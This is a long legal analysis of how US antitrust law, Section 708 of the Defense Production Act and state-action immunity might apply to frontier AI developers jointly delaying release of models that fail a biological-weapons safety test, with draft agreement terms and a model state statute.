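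On 17 September 2026 Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, who runs the Antitrust Division, said the administration was considering an update to the agencies' 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats that would address AI threats, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. An update would help developers that want to exchange warnings. But that guidance apparently did not satisfy everyone, since Congress added a statutory exemption for such sharing the following year, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

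### Joint research under the 1984 Act

Developers that do research together can already get some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. It covers joint ventures for research, experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. A laboratory where the four developers designed their biological-weapons test and studied safeguards would probably qualify.

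The Act gives such a venture two main benefits. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, not the per se rule. The participants can also limit the damages they might owe by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice must name the participants and describe the venture's nature and aims, and the government publishes a summary. If a customer later proves that the notified conduct caused a $200 million loss, the developers owe $200 million plus interest and legal costs, instead of $600 million plus costs. Both benefits also apply to claims under state antitrust law. The Act offers much stronger protection than a letter or a policy statement because it binds every court and every plaintiff.

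However, the Act does not protect a promise to delay release. Congress excluded agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products, apart from some arrangements for the venture's own output. It also excluded limits on selling products that participants developed outside the venture. The four developers build their models separately, so both exclusions apply to their promise. The promise therefore remains subject to ordinary antitrust law, including the per se rule and treble damages, though the exclusions do not themselves make it illegal.

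The Act would give no more protection to a coordinated pause in development. It excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of confidential information from the venture. The developers might use this exception to protect secrets they had shared with the laboratory. They could hardly use it to justify a halt in training, because a pause is meant to prevent a disaster rather than to protect secrets. Holland & Knight likewise concludes that existing statutory safe harbors, including this one, offer AI pacing agreements "only partial protection".

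One of the Chamber's experts suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. In 2004 Congress extended the Act to such organisations if they are open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. But the extension protects only the organisation, not the companies taking part. Four developers that wrote a test for themselves would also fail to meet the conditions. They could reduce their antitrust risk by giving the test to a broader body and each adopting its standard separately, but they would lose the mutual promise that made their agreement worth having.

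### The missing collaboration guidelines

Until recently, companies could also consult the agencies' general guidelines of 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said they would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or, for joint research, if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. Neither assurance covered agreements that are illegal per se or that a court would condemn without a detailed study of the market. The promise to delay release might therefore not have qualified for either, and four leading developers would probably have exceeded the 20 per cent limit.

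In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors, the FTC by a vote of three to two. The agencies thought the guidelines had fallen behind the case law and new technology, but did not replace them. Developers lost an explanation of how to organise a joint laboratory, including what information its members should keep from each other.

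The agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into what new guidelines should contain. The advice they have received is not very encouraging for a joint delay, since the Mercatus Center's questions about output and innovation would count against one, as would the state attorneys general's opposition to special exceptions. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new version should address. In mid-November most of the experts the Chamber asked about AI were still calling for guidance on safety cooperation, which suggests that the agencies had not yet issued any.

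New guidelines could remove much of the uncertainty about joint testing, but they could not exempt a joint delay from antitrust law. Mondaq illustrates this limit with the FTC's January 2025 statement on antitrust law and workers who organise. The FTC was interpreting an exemption Congress had already enacted. It could not have created one itself, and no comparable exemption exists for AI developers.

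### Do the two sides mean the same conduct?

Several prominent people have said that AI companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Much of their argument is persuasive, but most of it is not about joint decisions to hold back a model.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver for those talks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Perfil reports that Lehane compared them to safety work in the airline industry. Airlines can warn each other about a faulty part without agreeing to ground their fleets, so his claim does not extend to an agreement to hold back models.

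Woodward also thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and he offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. He was speaking about the guidance on cyber threats, and no company had yet asked for a meeting. Three weeks later, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. So at least some of the industry wants protection for more than exchanging warnings.

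Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wrote that existing laws deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI is not exempt from them. Her point covers what a developer owes the public when it sells a bad product, but does not address whether four developers may agree to keep one off the market.

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division in the same period, argues in remarks quoted by Mondaq that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. He distinguishes lawful sharing of information about threats from an exemption that might protect a cartel. A developer can make its own product safer without coordinating, but the four developers are worried about each other's products.

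Supporters of an exemption reply that guidance does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. This is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the developers do. They can probably share warnings about malicious prompts with only guidance, because a customer would struggle to show that such a warning had raised prices or kept a better product from the market. A customer who could not buy a withheld model would have a much easier case to make. Mondaq also warns that aggressive private litigants might try to punish AI firms even if regulators accept their safety measures.

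In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its experts about the harder case, in which competitors agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. It published seven anonymous answers. Most still rejected an exemption, and only one expert was willing to consider one, for explicit coordination and as an alternative to guidance. The answers are not a survey of the profession, but they show that an expert can oppose an exemption without believing that such an agreement is already legal. One expected the rule of reason to protect "legitimate cooperation" but warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models before release instead, because the major developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

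Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks AI companies have more legal room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests, and that the existing routes differ in how much protection and oversight they provide. He is probably right about testing and warnings, but developers need a statute to cover a joint delay. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Socony-Vacuum* that such statutes usually require officials designated by Congress to examine and approve the companies' plan. Congress had passed laws like this for railway consolidations and for associations of securities brokers, and officials kept supervising the brokers after giving approval.

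## How would a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act work?

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the existing federal law that comes closest to giving the four developers what they need. It allows federal officials to bring competitors together to write an agreement that serves the national defense. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver, and Section 708 offers some of both without a new law. But presidents have used it to secure supplies, such as medical equipment and nuclear fuel, and no court has decided whether it can protect an agreement to withhold a product.

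Congress passed the Act in 1950 to support the war effort in Korea. The Act is better known for letting the government compel companies to supply it, a power that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). But companies join a Section 708 agreement by choice. Section 708 originally gave them immunity for whatever they did at the President's request under such an agreement. In 1975 Congress replaced this immunity with a defence that companies must prove in court (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020, *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*).

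### Starting an agreement

Under the U.S. Code, the President must first find conditions that "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. The word "may" makes this standard fairly low, because the President does not have to show that an attack is likely. The President can then consult companies and other interested groups about an agreement. The four developers could ask an official to take up their idea. But if they signed their own contract first, it would not be protected, because the antitrust defense covers only agreements that the President initiated.

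The President can delegate this work to a Senate-confirmed official, such as a department head, who becomes the agreement's sponsor. The sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching industry, and must get the Attorney General's approval before doing so. Under Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) regulations, the sponsor then submits a proposal that gives the agreement's purpose, the facts behind the finding and the companies that would take part. Toto and colleagues note that the Attorney General has no deadline for answering. But in 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days, so the speed depends largely on how urgent officials think the matter is.

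The sponsor may skip the ten-day consultation only if the President personally determines that the agreement is necessary after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". This exception would not help developers who want to prevent a disaster.

The sponsor also needs procedural rules for writing and carrying out agreements. It must get the Attorney General's approval for the rules, give the public a chance to comment, and publish them at least 30 days before they take effect. A sponsor that can work under FEMA's existing regulations avoids this delay.

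### Meetings, approval and oversight

The companies write the agreement at meetings that the sponsor or a delegate chairs. Representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC chairman also take part. The chair must announce each meeting at least seven days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's journal of official notices. Anyone interested may attend and submit comments, unless the sponsor finds a legally recognised reason to close the meeting, such as national security or trade secrets. The developers would need closed meetings to discuss which questions get a model to give instructions for growing a pathogen.

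The chair sends a word-for-word transcript to the Attorney General and the FTC. The public can read the transcript and the finished agreement, except for material such as classified information and trade secrets. If officials withhold too much, a federal court in Washington can order them to release the material, and the officials have to justify withholding it.

Two officials must then approve the agreement in writing. The sponsor certifies that it is necessary for the national defense and sends a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must consult the FTC chairman, who has no veto, and then find that the agreement's purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" by a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The Attorney General publishes this finding in the Federal Register.

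The Attorney General's finding would probably be the hardest to obtain. The Attorney General would ask why each developer cannot publish its test results and decide separately what to release. The developers could answer that each would still gain by releasing a dangerous model, as in the earlier numerical example. But the officials who would advise on the finding are sceptical. Woodward of the Antitrust Division thinks existing law is flexible enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He was suggesting that the large companies want protection from new competitors.

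Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* (2026) found no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed Section 708 agreement. It suggests this is because the agencies may revise a proposal together before the final decision. The Attorney General might therefore ask the developers to narrow their agreement before deciding whether to reject it.

Once the companies have an agreement, they can adopt a plan of action, which is a documented method of carrying it out. A plan needs the same two approvals as the agreement. The four developers could put their general promises in the agreement and the details of the biological-weapons test in a plan. If they later wanted to cover another hazard within the agreement's scope, they could add a plan without renegotiating the agreement.

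An agreement or plan lasts five years. It can continue for another five if the sponsor repeats its certification and the Attorney General repeats the finding. While it is in force, the companies must keep records and let officials inspect them, and a federal employee must attend every meeting. The participants must be reasonably representative of their industry or its relevant segment. Four leading developers might represent the frontier, but a rival outside the group could dispute this, especially if its business depends on publishing model weights.

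The Attorney General and the FTC chairman monitor whether the companies are following the agreement and whether it is harming competition. Either the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement in writing at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chairman. The antitrust protection immediately stops for anything the companies do afterwards. A new administration could therefore end the four developers' protection in the middle of a delay. If they kept holding back together, they would be in the same position as the oil companies that kept buying gasoline after their statute expired in 1935.

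### What the developers would have to prove

Suppose a business customer sues the four developers for treble damages because their approved agreement kept a better model off the market. Under subsection (j) of Section 708, the developers would have to prove that:

- they acted to carry out a voluntary agreement, or a plan of action under it;
- the President initiated the agreement, and officials approved it, and any plan, as Section 708 requires;
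- the approved agreement or plan specified their conduct or included it within its scope;
- the President or the President's designee authorised and actively supervised the agreement or plan;
- they complied with Section 708, with the regulations and with the terms of the agreement or plan.

The defence also covers the negotiations, so the developers would be protected while they wrote the agreement with officials, before it was approved. They would still have to show that the President had initiated the agreement and that they had followed the rules. But the defence probably does not cover a joint delay during the negotiations, because that would mean carrying out the agreement before its approval. Until the approvals arrived, each developer would have to decide separately whether to hold back its models.

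Section 708 does not define active supervision, although courts have developed a standard for it in cases about conduct that a US state has authorised. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that FEMA's draft of its 2020 pandemic agreement limited the defence to acts that a FEMA official had overseen and approved. The developers would be safest if an official reviewed the evidence and signed a decision each time a model failed the test. If an official only sat through their meetings, a plaintiff could argue that the companies were supervising themselves.

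The customer can defeat the defence by showing that the developers acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The statute puts the burden of proving this purpose on the person suing, although the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists its absence among the things that companies must prove. Between 1975 and 1991, companies had to prove that they had acted in good faith. Congress dropped this requirement because, in the words of a House report, it was "vague and unreasonably difficult". Toto and colleagues suggest that the remaining exception covers only conduct that aims solely to break the law and goes beyond the approved agreement. On that reading, the exception would apply to developers who used a safety meeting to fix prices, but not to developers who knew that their approved delay would reduce competition.

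If the developers establish the defence, it defeats both civil and criminal claims under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It protects them far better than a business review letter or the 1984 research statute does, but they might spend years in court before establishing it.

The defence also may not cover every claim. Lawyers who bring antitrust class actions often add claims under state consumer-protection law or for unjust enrichment, meaning a gain the defendant should not be allowed to keep. The subscribers who sued in September could do the same. Toto and colleagues argue that the defence should cover such substitutes for antitrust claims, or that federal law should override them. The Congressional Research Service is doubtful, because Section 708's definition of antitrust law includes the federal ban on unfair methods of competition but leaves out the ban on unfair or deceptive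 practices. It notes that a federal court let state consumer-protection claims go forward, alongside state antitrust claims, against generic drug makers accused of fixing prices. It suggests that Congress widen the defence.

Subsection (o) contains a separate defence to claims for breach of contract. Suppose a developer promised a customer access to its next model by March, then withheld the model under the voluntary agreement. The developer could defend itself by showing that the breach resulted mainly from action it took "during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. It would still have to limit the customer's losses, perhaps by offering an older model at a lower price. The defence might fail if the President started the process by finding only a possible threat, because the customer could argue that a possible threat is not yet an emergency. Developers should therefore write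 a right to delay into their customer contracts rather than rely on this defence.

### How presidents have used Section 708

In the Act's first year, the government approved 30 voluntary agreements, including some among makers of tanks, artillery shells and military trucks, according to Toto and colleagues. The federal Maritime Administration sponsors a later one, the Voluntary Tanker Agreement. Tanker owners agree to make ships available when the military needs more capacity to move fuel. Because the owners are competitors, coordinating their fleets would carry an antitrust risk without Section 708.

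During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Section 708 for civilian supplies. On 27 March 2020 President Trump authorised the health and homeland security secretaries to arrange voluntary agreements. FEMA published a draft agreement on 19 May and held a public meeting two days later. The draft created a committee chaired by a FEMA executive, with members from other agencies and from companies that had resources or expertise in medical supplies. The companies could share information about supply problems and future demand, and cooperate in making, allocating and distributing critical supplies. The antitrust defence did not cover anything a company did before it joined or after it left.

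The second Trump administration has used Section 708 for nuclear fuel and munitions. In an executive order on rebuilding the nuclear industry, Trump called for a consortium of US nuclear energy companies, which the Energy Department sponsors. The Antitrust Division approved new versions of the consortium's agreement and plans in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary...*. The companies may work together on the whole fuel supply chain, from mining and enrichment to recycling, to end US reactors' dependence on foreign enriched uranium.

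In June 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump signed a memo on munitions. In it, he found that fragile supply chains, limited production capacity and related bottlenecks could impair the country's ability to produce and sustain supplies of missiles and other weapons (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). The memo gave Hegseth the power to arrange agreements among manufacturers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said companies would discuss "nasty issues in the supply chain or industrial base" (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*).

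The process can take months. Even during a pandemic, FEMA took almost two months after the President's order to publish a draft. The munitions effort had been under way for nine months before Trump signed the memo, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The four developers would therefore need an agreement in place before any of them had a dangerous model ready to sell.

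According to Mondaq, no court has published a decision on the defence for any of these agreements. The developers would therefore have no precedent showing how closely a judge would examine the President's finding, or how much supervision would be enough.

### Can it cover an agreement to withhold a product?

The developers' best argument starts with the Act's definition of national defense, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes in full. The definition covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, among other things, and "any directly related activity". It also includes certain emergency preparedness activities and the protection of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the Act says homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks. An agreement that keeps a terrorist from getting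 expert help with a biological weapon seems to fit. If providing medical supplies for a natural pandemic can serve the national defense, preventing a deliberate one can too.

The developers can also cite the history of subsection (c). Until 2009, voluntary agreements had to serve the country's defense by developing preparedness programs and expanding "productive capacity and supply" beyond essential civilian needs. An agreement to withhold a product would almost certainly have failed this test. Congress then deleted that requirement, and an agreement now only has to "help provide for the national defense". The developers can argue that a court should not restore a limit Congress removed.

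Section 708's heading still refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply". A plaintiff would rely on this, but courts use headings only to interpret unclear wording. The heading also lists preparedness separately from supply, and a scheme for testing models before release could be a preparedness program.

The plaintiff could reply that the wording is unclear, so the court should look to the heading and the rest of the Act. The statute is called the Defense Production Act, and its main powers help the government obtain goods. The definition of national defense opens with production and construction, and most of the other items are things the government might need industry to supply. In this context, "homeland security" could mean programs that provide equipment or services for homeland security. The plaintiff could add that deleting a few words from a law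 about increasing production would be an odd way for Congress to authorise companies to limit it.

Past practice supports the plaintiff too, because the agreements for tankers, medical supplies, nuclear fuel and munitions all aimed to make something available. The developers' closest example is the pandemic agreement, which allowed companies to cooperate in allocating scarce supplies. That could mean making other buyers wait so that hospitals got masks. But the agreement still aimed to get masks to the people who needed them most, while the four developers would be keeping a model from all their customers.

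The plaintiff could also argue that the defence does not cover holding back a model. In 1991 Congress changed its wording from "any act or omission to act" to "any action taken" to carry out an agreement, and failing to release a model sounds like an omission. This argument is fairly weak. The plaintiff is suing over the agreement, and signing it, testing a model and placing it on hold are all actions. Another part of Section 708 still mentions immunity for an "act or omission", and FEMA promised in its 2020 draft to protect omissions as well. Congress rewrote the defence partly to make it easier to use, so it probably did not mean to exclude restraint.

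A more serious difficulty is that judges generally read exceptions to antitrust law narrowly. When Congress removed the original immunity in 1975, a Senate report said that immunity "should never be granted except in language that limits and narrows" it. A plaintiff could also cite political criticism of the Act's growth. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". This criticism shows that presidents have often stretched the Act, but a judge might decide that the developers' agreement stretches it too far.

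The Act's text probably allows a narrow agreement about biological weapons. The threat is specific, preventing it falls within homeland security, and Congress deleted the words that would have been the biggest obstacle. A similar argument would support a pause triggered by a model's ability to attack computer systems, because the definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The broader limits that Amodei has discussed, on computing power or on using AI to improve AI, would be harder to defend. Officials would have to show that slower progress in general helps the national defense, even though the military may want better models as soon as possible.

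The developers would take a large risk by relying on this reading, because a court could later reject it. Section 707 protects companies that comply with a rule or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid, but a voluntary agreement is not an order. Section 708 also provides that its own defence is the only antitrust immunity the Act creates. If a judge decided that Section 708 does not cover withholding a product, the developers might owe treble damages for the whole delay, even though the President, the sponsor and the Attorney General had all approved the agreement.

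### When does the authority expire?

Section 708 has no expiry date, although most of the Act does. It is one of four provisions exempt from the expiry clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The U.S. Code is consistent with this, since it prints a notice of termination after Sections 706 and 709 but not after Section 708. Congress has repeatedly extended the expiry date for the rest of the Act. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

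The rest of the Act appears to expire on 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft, would have moved the expiration to that date from 30 September. The temporary funding bill that followed became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, which reports that it extended another program in the draft to 11 December.

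A lapse could still put the immunity under a Section 708 agreement at risk. The definition of national defense is not one of the four exempt provisions, so it would expire with the rest of the Act. A court might then give the phrase its ordinary meaning, which is closer to military defense and less helpful to AI developers. A plaintiff seeking treble damages could also cite a 1975 law that denies immunity for anything companies do after "the expiration or repeal" of the Act. The developers would have a good answer, since the Act as a whole has not expired if Congress deliberately kept Section 708 in force.

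The DPA Modernization Act, a pending bill, would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The bill would also add preparing for and responding to public health emergencies to the definition of national defense. That change would strengthen the argument for an agreement about biological weapons, but it would not settle whether withholding a product can count as serving the national defense.

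### An outline for the four developers

The President's finding could follow the munitions memo, which cited weaknesses that might impair future production before supplies had run out. The finding could state that advanced AI models may soon give substantial help to people trying to make biological weapons, that competition pushes developers to release such models, and that nobody can recall published weights. It should cite test results, in a classified annex if necessary, and explain how the agreement would protect homeland security. The President could name the Secretary of Homeland Security as sponsor, since the secretary's department already administers the Section 708 process. The finding should avoid general claims that AI is moving too fast, because these would weaken the link to a direct threat.

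The developers could also improve their legal position by agreeing to produce something. They could promise to build safeguards together and to supply withheld models to approved government researchers working on vaccines and detection. The agreement would then increase the supply of tools for biological defense, and the delay in commercial release would support that work. A judge who thinks the Act is about production would find this easier to accept than an agreement only to withhold models.

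The agreement itself could contain these terms:

1. The developers keep the shared test and the promise to delay release from their original agreement, but approved government researchers may use a withheld model.
2. The developers will not discuss prices, pay, customers, training plans or the release dates of models that have passed.
3. Any other frontier developer may join on the same terms.
4. A developer may leave after six months' notice, but a model already on hold stays on hold until its safeguards pass.
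5. A developer that breaks its promise pays a penalty set in advance.
6. The agreement ends after five years unless officials renew it. If officials end it early, each developer decides for itself what to do with its withheld models.

The agreement needs a rule on leaving because FEMA's draft ended a company's protection when it withdrew. Without a notice period, a developer could leave on the day its model failed the test. The terms would also have to state that a departing developer remains a participant for any model still on hold, so that it keeps the defence while it complies. Section 708 does not mention penalties, but a penalty in the approved terms would fall within the agreement's scope.

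The plan of action would explain how to carry out these terms. An independent laboratory would run the test and send the score to the model's developer and the sponsor. If the score was too high, an official would review the evidence and confirm the hold in writing within, say, five working days. The official would tell the other developers that a hold had begun, but not what the model could do or when it might be ready. Rivals would learn much less this way than if the developer notified them directly, and the official's decision would be evidence of active supervision.

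The developer would add safeguards, and the laboratory would test them. The official would lift the hold once the safeguards passed, and would review any remaining hold every 90 days so that none continued through neglect. The plan would also need rules for records and inspections. The test questions and dangerous results would stay secret under the exceptions for classified information and trade secrets, and the public could read the rest.

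Even this version would bind only the companies that signed it. If a fifth developer refused to join, Section 708 would give the sponsor no power to stop it from releasing an equally dangerous model.

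## Could a US state authorise the agreement?

A US state could probably protect the four developers' agreement from federal antitrust law. Its legislature would have to deliberately replace competition with regulation, and its officials would have to decide for themselves whether each dangerous model stays off the market. California enacted two laws on AI audits in September 2026, but neither meets these conditions. Even a well-drafted state law would leave the developers open to antitrust claims under the laws of other states and countries, and Congress could override it.

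### Raisins and wine

Federal antitrust law does not apply to a state's own regulation. This rule, the state-action doctrine, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about raisins. Growers in one part of California produced almost all the raisins eaten in the United States, and a glut had driven prices down. Under a state programme for the 1940 crop, growers could sell only 30 per cent of their standard raisins freely. They had to deliver the rest to a committee, which sold some in a way meant to keep the market stable and diverted others to by-products. The price paid to growers rose from $45 a ton to at least $55. A grower and packer named Brown sued to stop the programme.

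The Court assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had organised it privately, but it found no sign that Congress had meant the Act to restrain a state. Growers had proposed the programme, and a committee drawn mostly from their nominees had written it. A state commission then had to hold public hearings and could change the programme before approving it, and the state enforced it with fines and prison. The four developers could follow a similar path by proposing a limit on their own sales for a state to adopt. However, the Court warned that a state cannot create immunity just by authorising companies to violate the Sherman Act.

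The Court turned this warning into a test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices with the state and barred wholesalers from selling to shops at any other price. The state accused Midcal, a wholesaler, of selling 27 cases below the prices in the Gallo winery's schedule. Midcal admitted the sales but challenged the pricing law.

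The Court set two conditions for immunity. The legislature must have clearly articulated a policy of restricting competition, and the state must actively supervise what private companies do under that policy. The wine law met the first condition because the legislature plainly meant to let producers control prices. It failed the second because California enforced whatever prices the producers chose without checking whether they were reasonable, so the Court treated the arrangement as essentially private price-fixing.

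### How the courts tightened the test

Some states tried to supervise by reserving a right to object. In Wisconsin and Montana, title insurers, which protect buyers of property against flaws in their ownership, jointly set their fees for searching property records. The fees took effect unless the state rejected them within a fixed period. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court refused immunity because officials had hardly used their power. They had checked most filings only for arithmetic errors and had not checked some at all. One filing took effect in Montana even though the insurers had not supplied information the state requested. In Wisconsin, the insurers supplied such information seven years late.

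The insurers wanted broad immunity, but Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states told the Court that this would not serve the states' interests. If any regulation could shield price-fixing, a legislature might accidentally grant immunity whenever it regulated an industry.

*FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013) made clear articulation harder to show. A local hospital authority in Georgia had bought the only other hospital in its county, under a state law that allowed such authorities to acquire hospitals. The Court unanimously refused immunity, because an authority can buy hospitals without reducing competition. The loss of competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of using the power the legislature granted, a test the Court repeated two years later in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

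The 2015 case was mainly about supervision. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors and their suppliers to stop, and the competitors left the market. The board argued that a state agency needs no supervision.

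The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that when people who compete in a market control the board that regulates it, the state must actively supervise them. The majority thought that competitors easily confuse their own interests with the state's goals, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. In dissent, Justice Alito argued that antitrust law does not apply to state agencies and "that is the end of the matter" (quoted in Troutman's *The State Action Doctrine*).

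The majority also listed what active supervision always requires. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, must have the power to veto or change the decision, and may not be a competitor in the market. The state must actually decide, since the "mere potential" for supervision is not enough. Any further requirements would depend on the circumstances, but the Court did not expect officials to manage a board from day to day.

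### Would the four developers qualify?

Without a statute, the four developers have no state policy to rely on, so their agreement does not qualify for immunity. A vague statute would not help much. If a legislature wrote that "frontier developers may cooperate to make AI safe", a customer could argue that withholding models is not the ordinary result of that permission, because developers can cooperate by sharing warnings or building tests.

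Suppose instead that the statute expressly allowed joint delays and let the developers' agreement take effect unless an agency objected within 30 days. The developers would then lack immunity for the same reason the title insurers did. If the statute gave the decisions to a board on which the developers' own safety researchers held most of the seats, they would lack it for the same reason the dentists did. This would be so even if the researchers were right that a model was dangerous, because the Court asks whether the decision belongs to the state, not whether it was wise.

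A less obvious problem is that the agreement requires a developer to stop a release as soon as its model scores above the agreed level, before any official has looked at the evidence. The restraint would be private for the first days, and a plaintiff could sue over that period.

The legislature could solve this by ordering a short delay itself, which would give officials time to decide whether to continue the hold. In a 1986 case about rent control in Berkeley, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a restraint imposed by government alone does not become an agreement between competitors just because they all have to obey it.

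The developers could safely ask for such a law together, because a separate rule, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, generally exempts joint efforts to influence public officials from antitrust law. But they could not start withholding models together while they waited for an answer.

### A draft statute

A statute that met the Court's requirements could contain these provisions:

1. Competition pushes frontier developers to release models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The state intends to replace competition with regulation in decisions about releasing those models, even if customers have to wait for better products.
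2. Frontier developers may agree to withhold such models only on terms that the agency has approved in writing. They may not agree on prices, pay, customers or training.
3. After a public hearing, the agency chooses the test, the score that triggers a hold and the safeguards that end it. The agency may reject or change anything the developers propose.
4. A developer whose model exceeds the score may not release it for ten working days. Within that time the agency must examine the evidence and decide in writing whether to extend, change or lift the hold. If the agency makes no decision, the hold ends.
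5. The agency must review an extended hold every 90 days. If it does not renew the hold in writing, the hold ends.
6. Nobody who works for a frontier developer or has a financial interest in one may take part in the agency's decisions.
7. Developers that follow the agency's decisions do not violate this state's antitrust law.

The opening provision is blunt because a court must be able to see that the legislature foresaw and accepted the loss of competition. The last provision is necessary because the state-action doctrine limits only federal antitrust law.

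If a hold ends when officials miss a deadline, a slow agency could let a dangerous model onto the market, though the developer could still decide on its own to hold it back. If officials' silence extended the hold instead, the state would be in the same position as Wisconsin and Montana.

Officials would have to judge whether the test measures real help with a weapon, and whether the chosen score marks a serious increase in danger. Confirming that a laboratory had followed its procedure would not be enough. For each model, officials would also have to decide whether the proposed safeguards are good enough. They might also consider whether the developer could safely sell filtered access while keeping the weights private. The laboratory could run the tests and recommend an answer, as long as officials examined the recommendation and made the decision.

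If a state did all this, its protection would have one advantage over the Defense Production Act defence, which a plaintiff can defeat by proving an unlawful purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that those who qualify for state-action immunity do not lose it because a plaintiff questions their motives. But in the title insurance case, it put the burden of showing active supervision on the companies claiming immunity. The four developers would therefore need a written record of what officials had reviewed and why they had approved each hold.

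### Do California's new laws authorise anything?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) says they set standards for audits and independent assessments of AI systems, which matches their texts. Neither law articulates a policy of displacing competition between developers.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set out, by 1 January 2028, how an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models can qualify as an "independent verification organization" and how it can lose that status. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit before releasing a model. The state does not endorse any model. A defendant sued over harm from an AI system may cite an audit as evidence,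 but the audit does not settle the case. The law does not let the agency block a release, and it does not mention agreements to delay one.

The developers' best argument from SB 813 would rest on the working groups that the agency must convene to advise on standards and procedures. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, so the legislature expected rivals to meet and discuss safety. But rivals can advise the state on how to choose a good auditor without promising each other anything about their models. A joint delay is not the ordinary result of these meetings, so a court would probably reject the argument for the same reason as in the hospital case.

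Under AB 1405, California must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence. The register doesn't limit competition between the companies that build models.

The two laws could still help a state that wanted to authorise joint delays. An organisation approved under SB 813 could run the biological-weapons test, and its independence would make the results more credible. But it would be a private body, and the developer could pay for its work. State officials would still have to review its findings and take the decision, which neither law requires them to do.

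### Could state officials judge a dangerous model?

California came close to creating a more specialised body. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have established an AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which is supposed to choose competent auditors. That takes some expertise, but less than deciding whether a particular model can help someone grow a pathogen.

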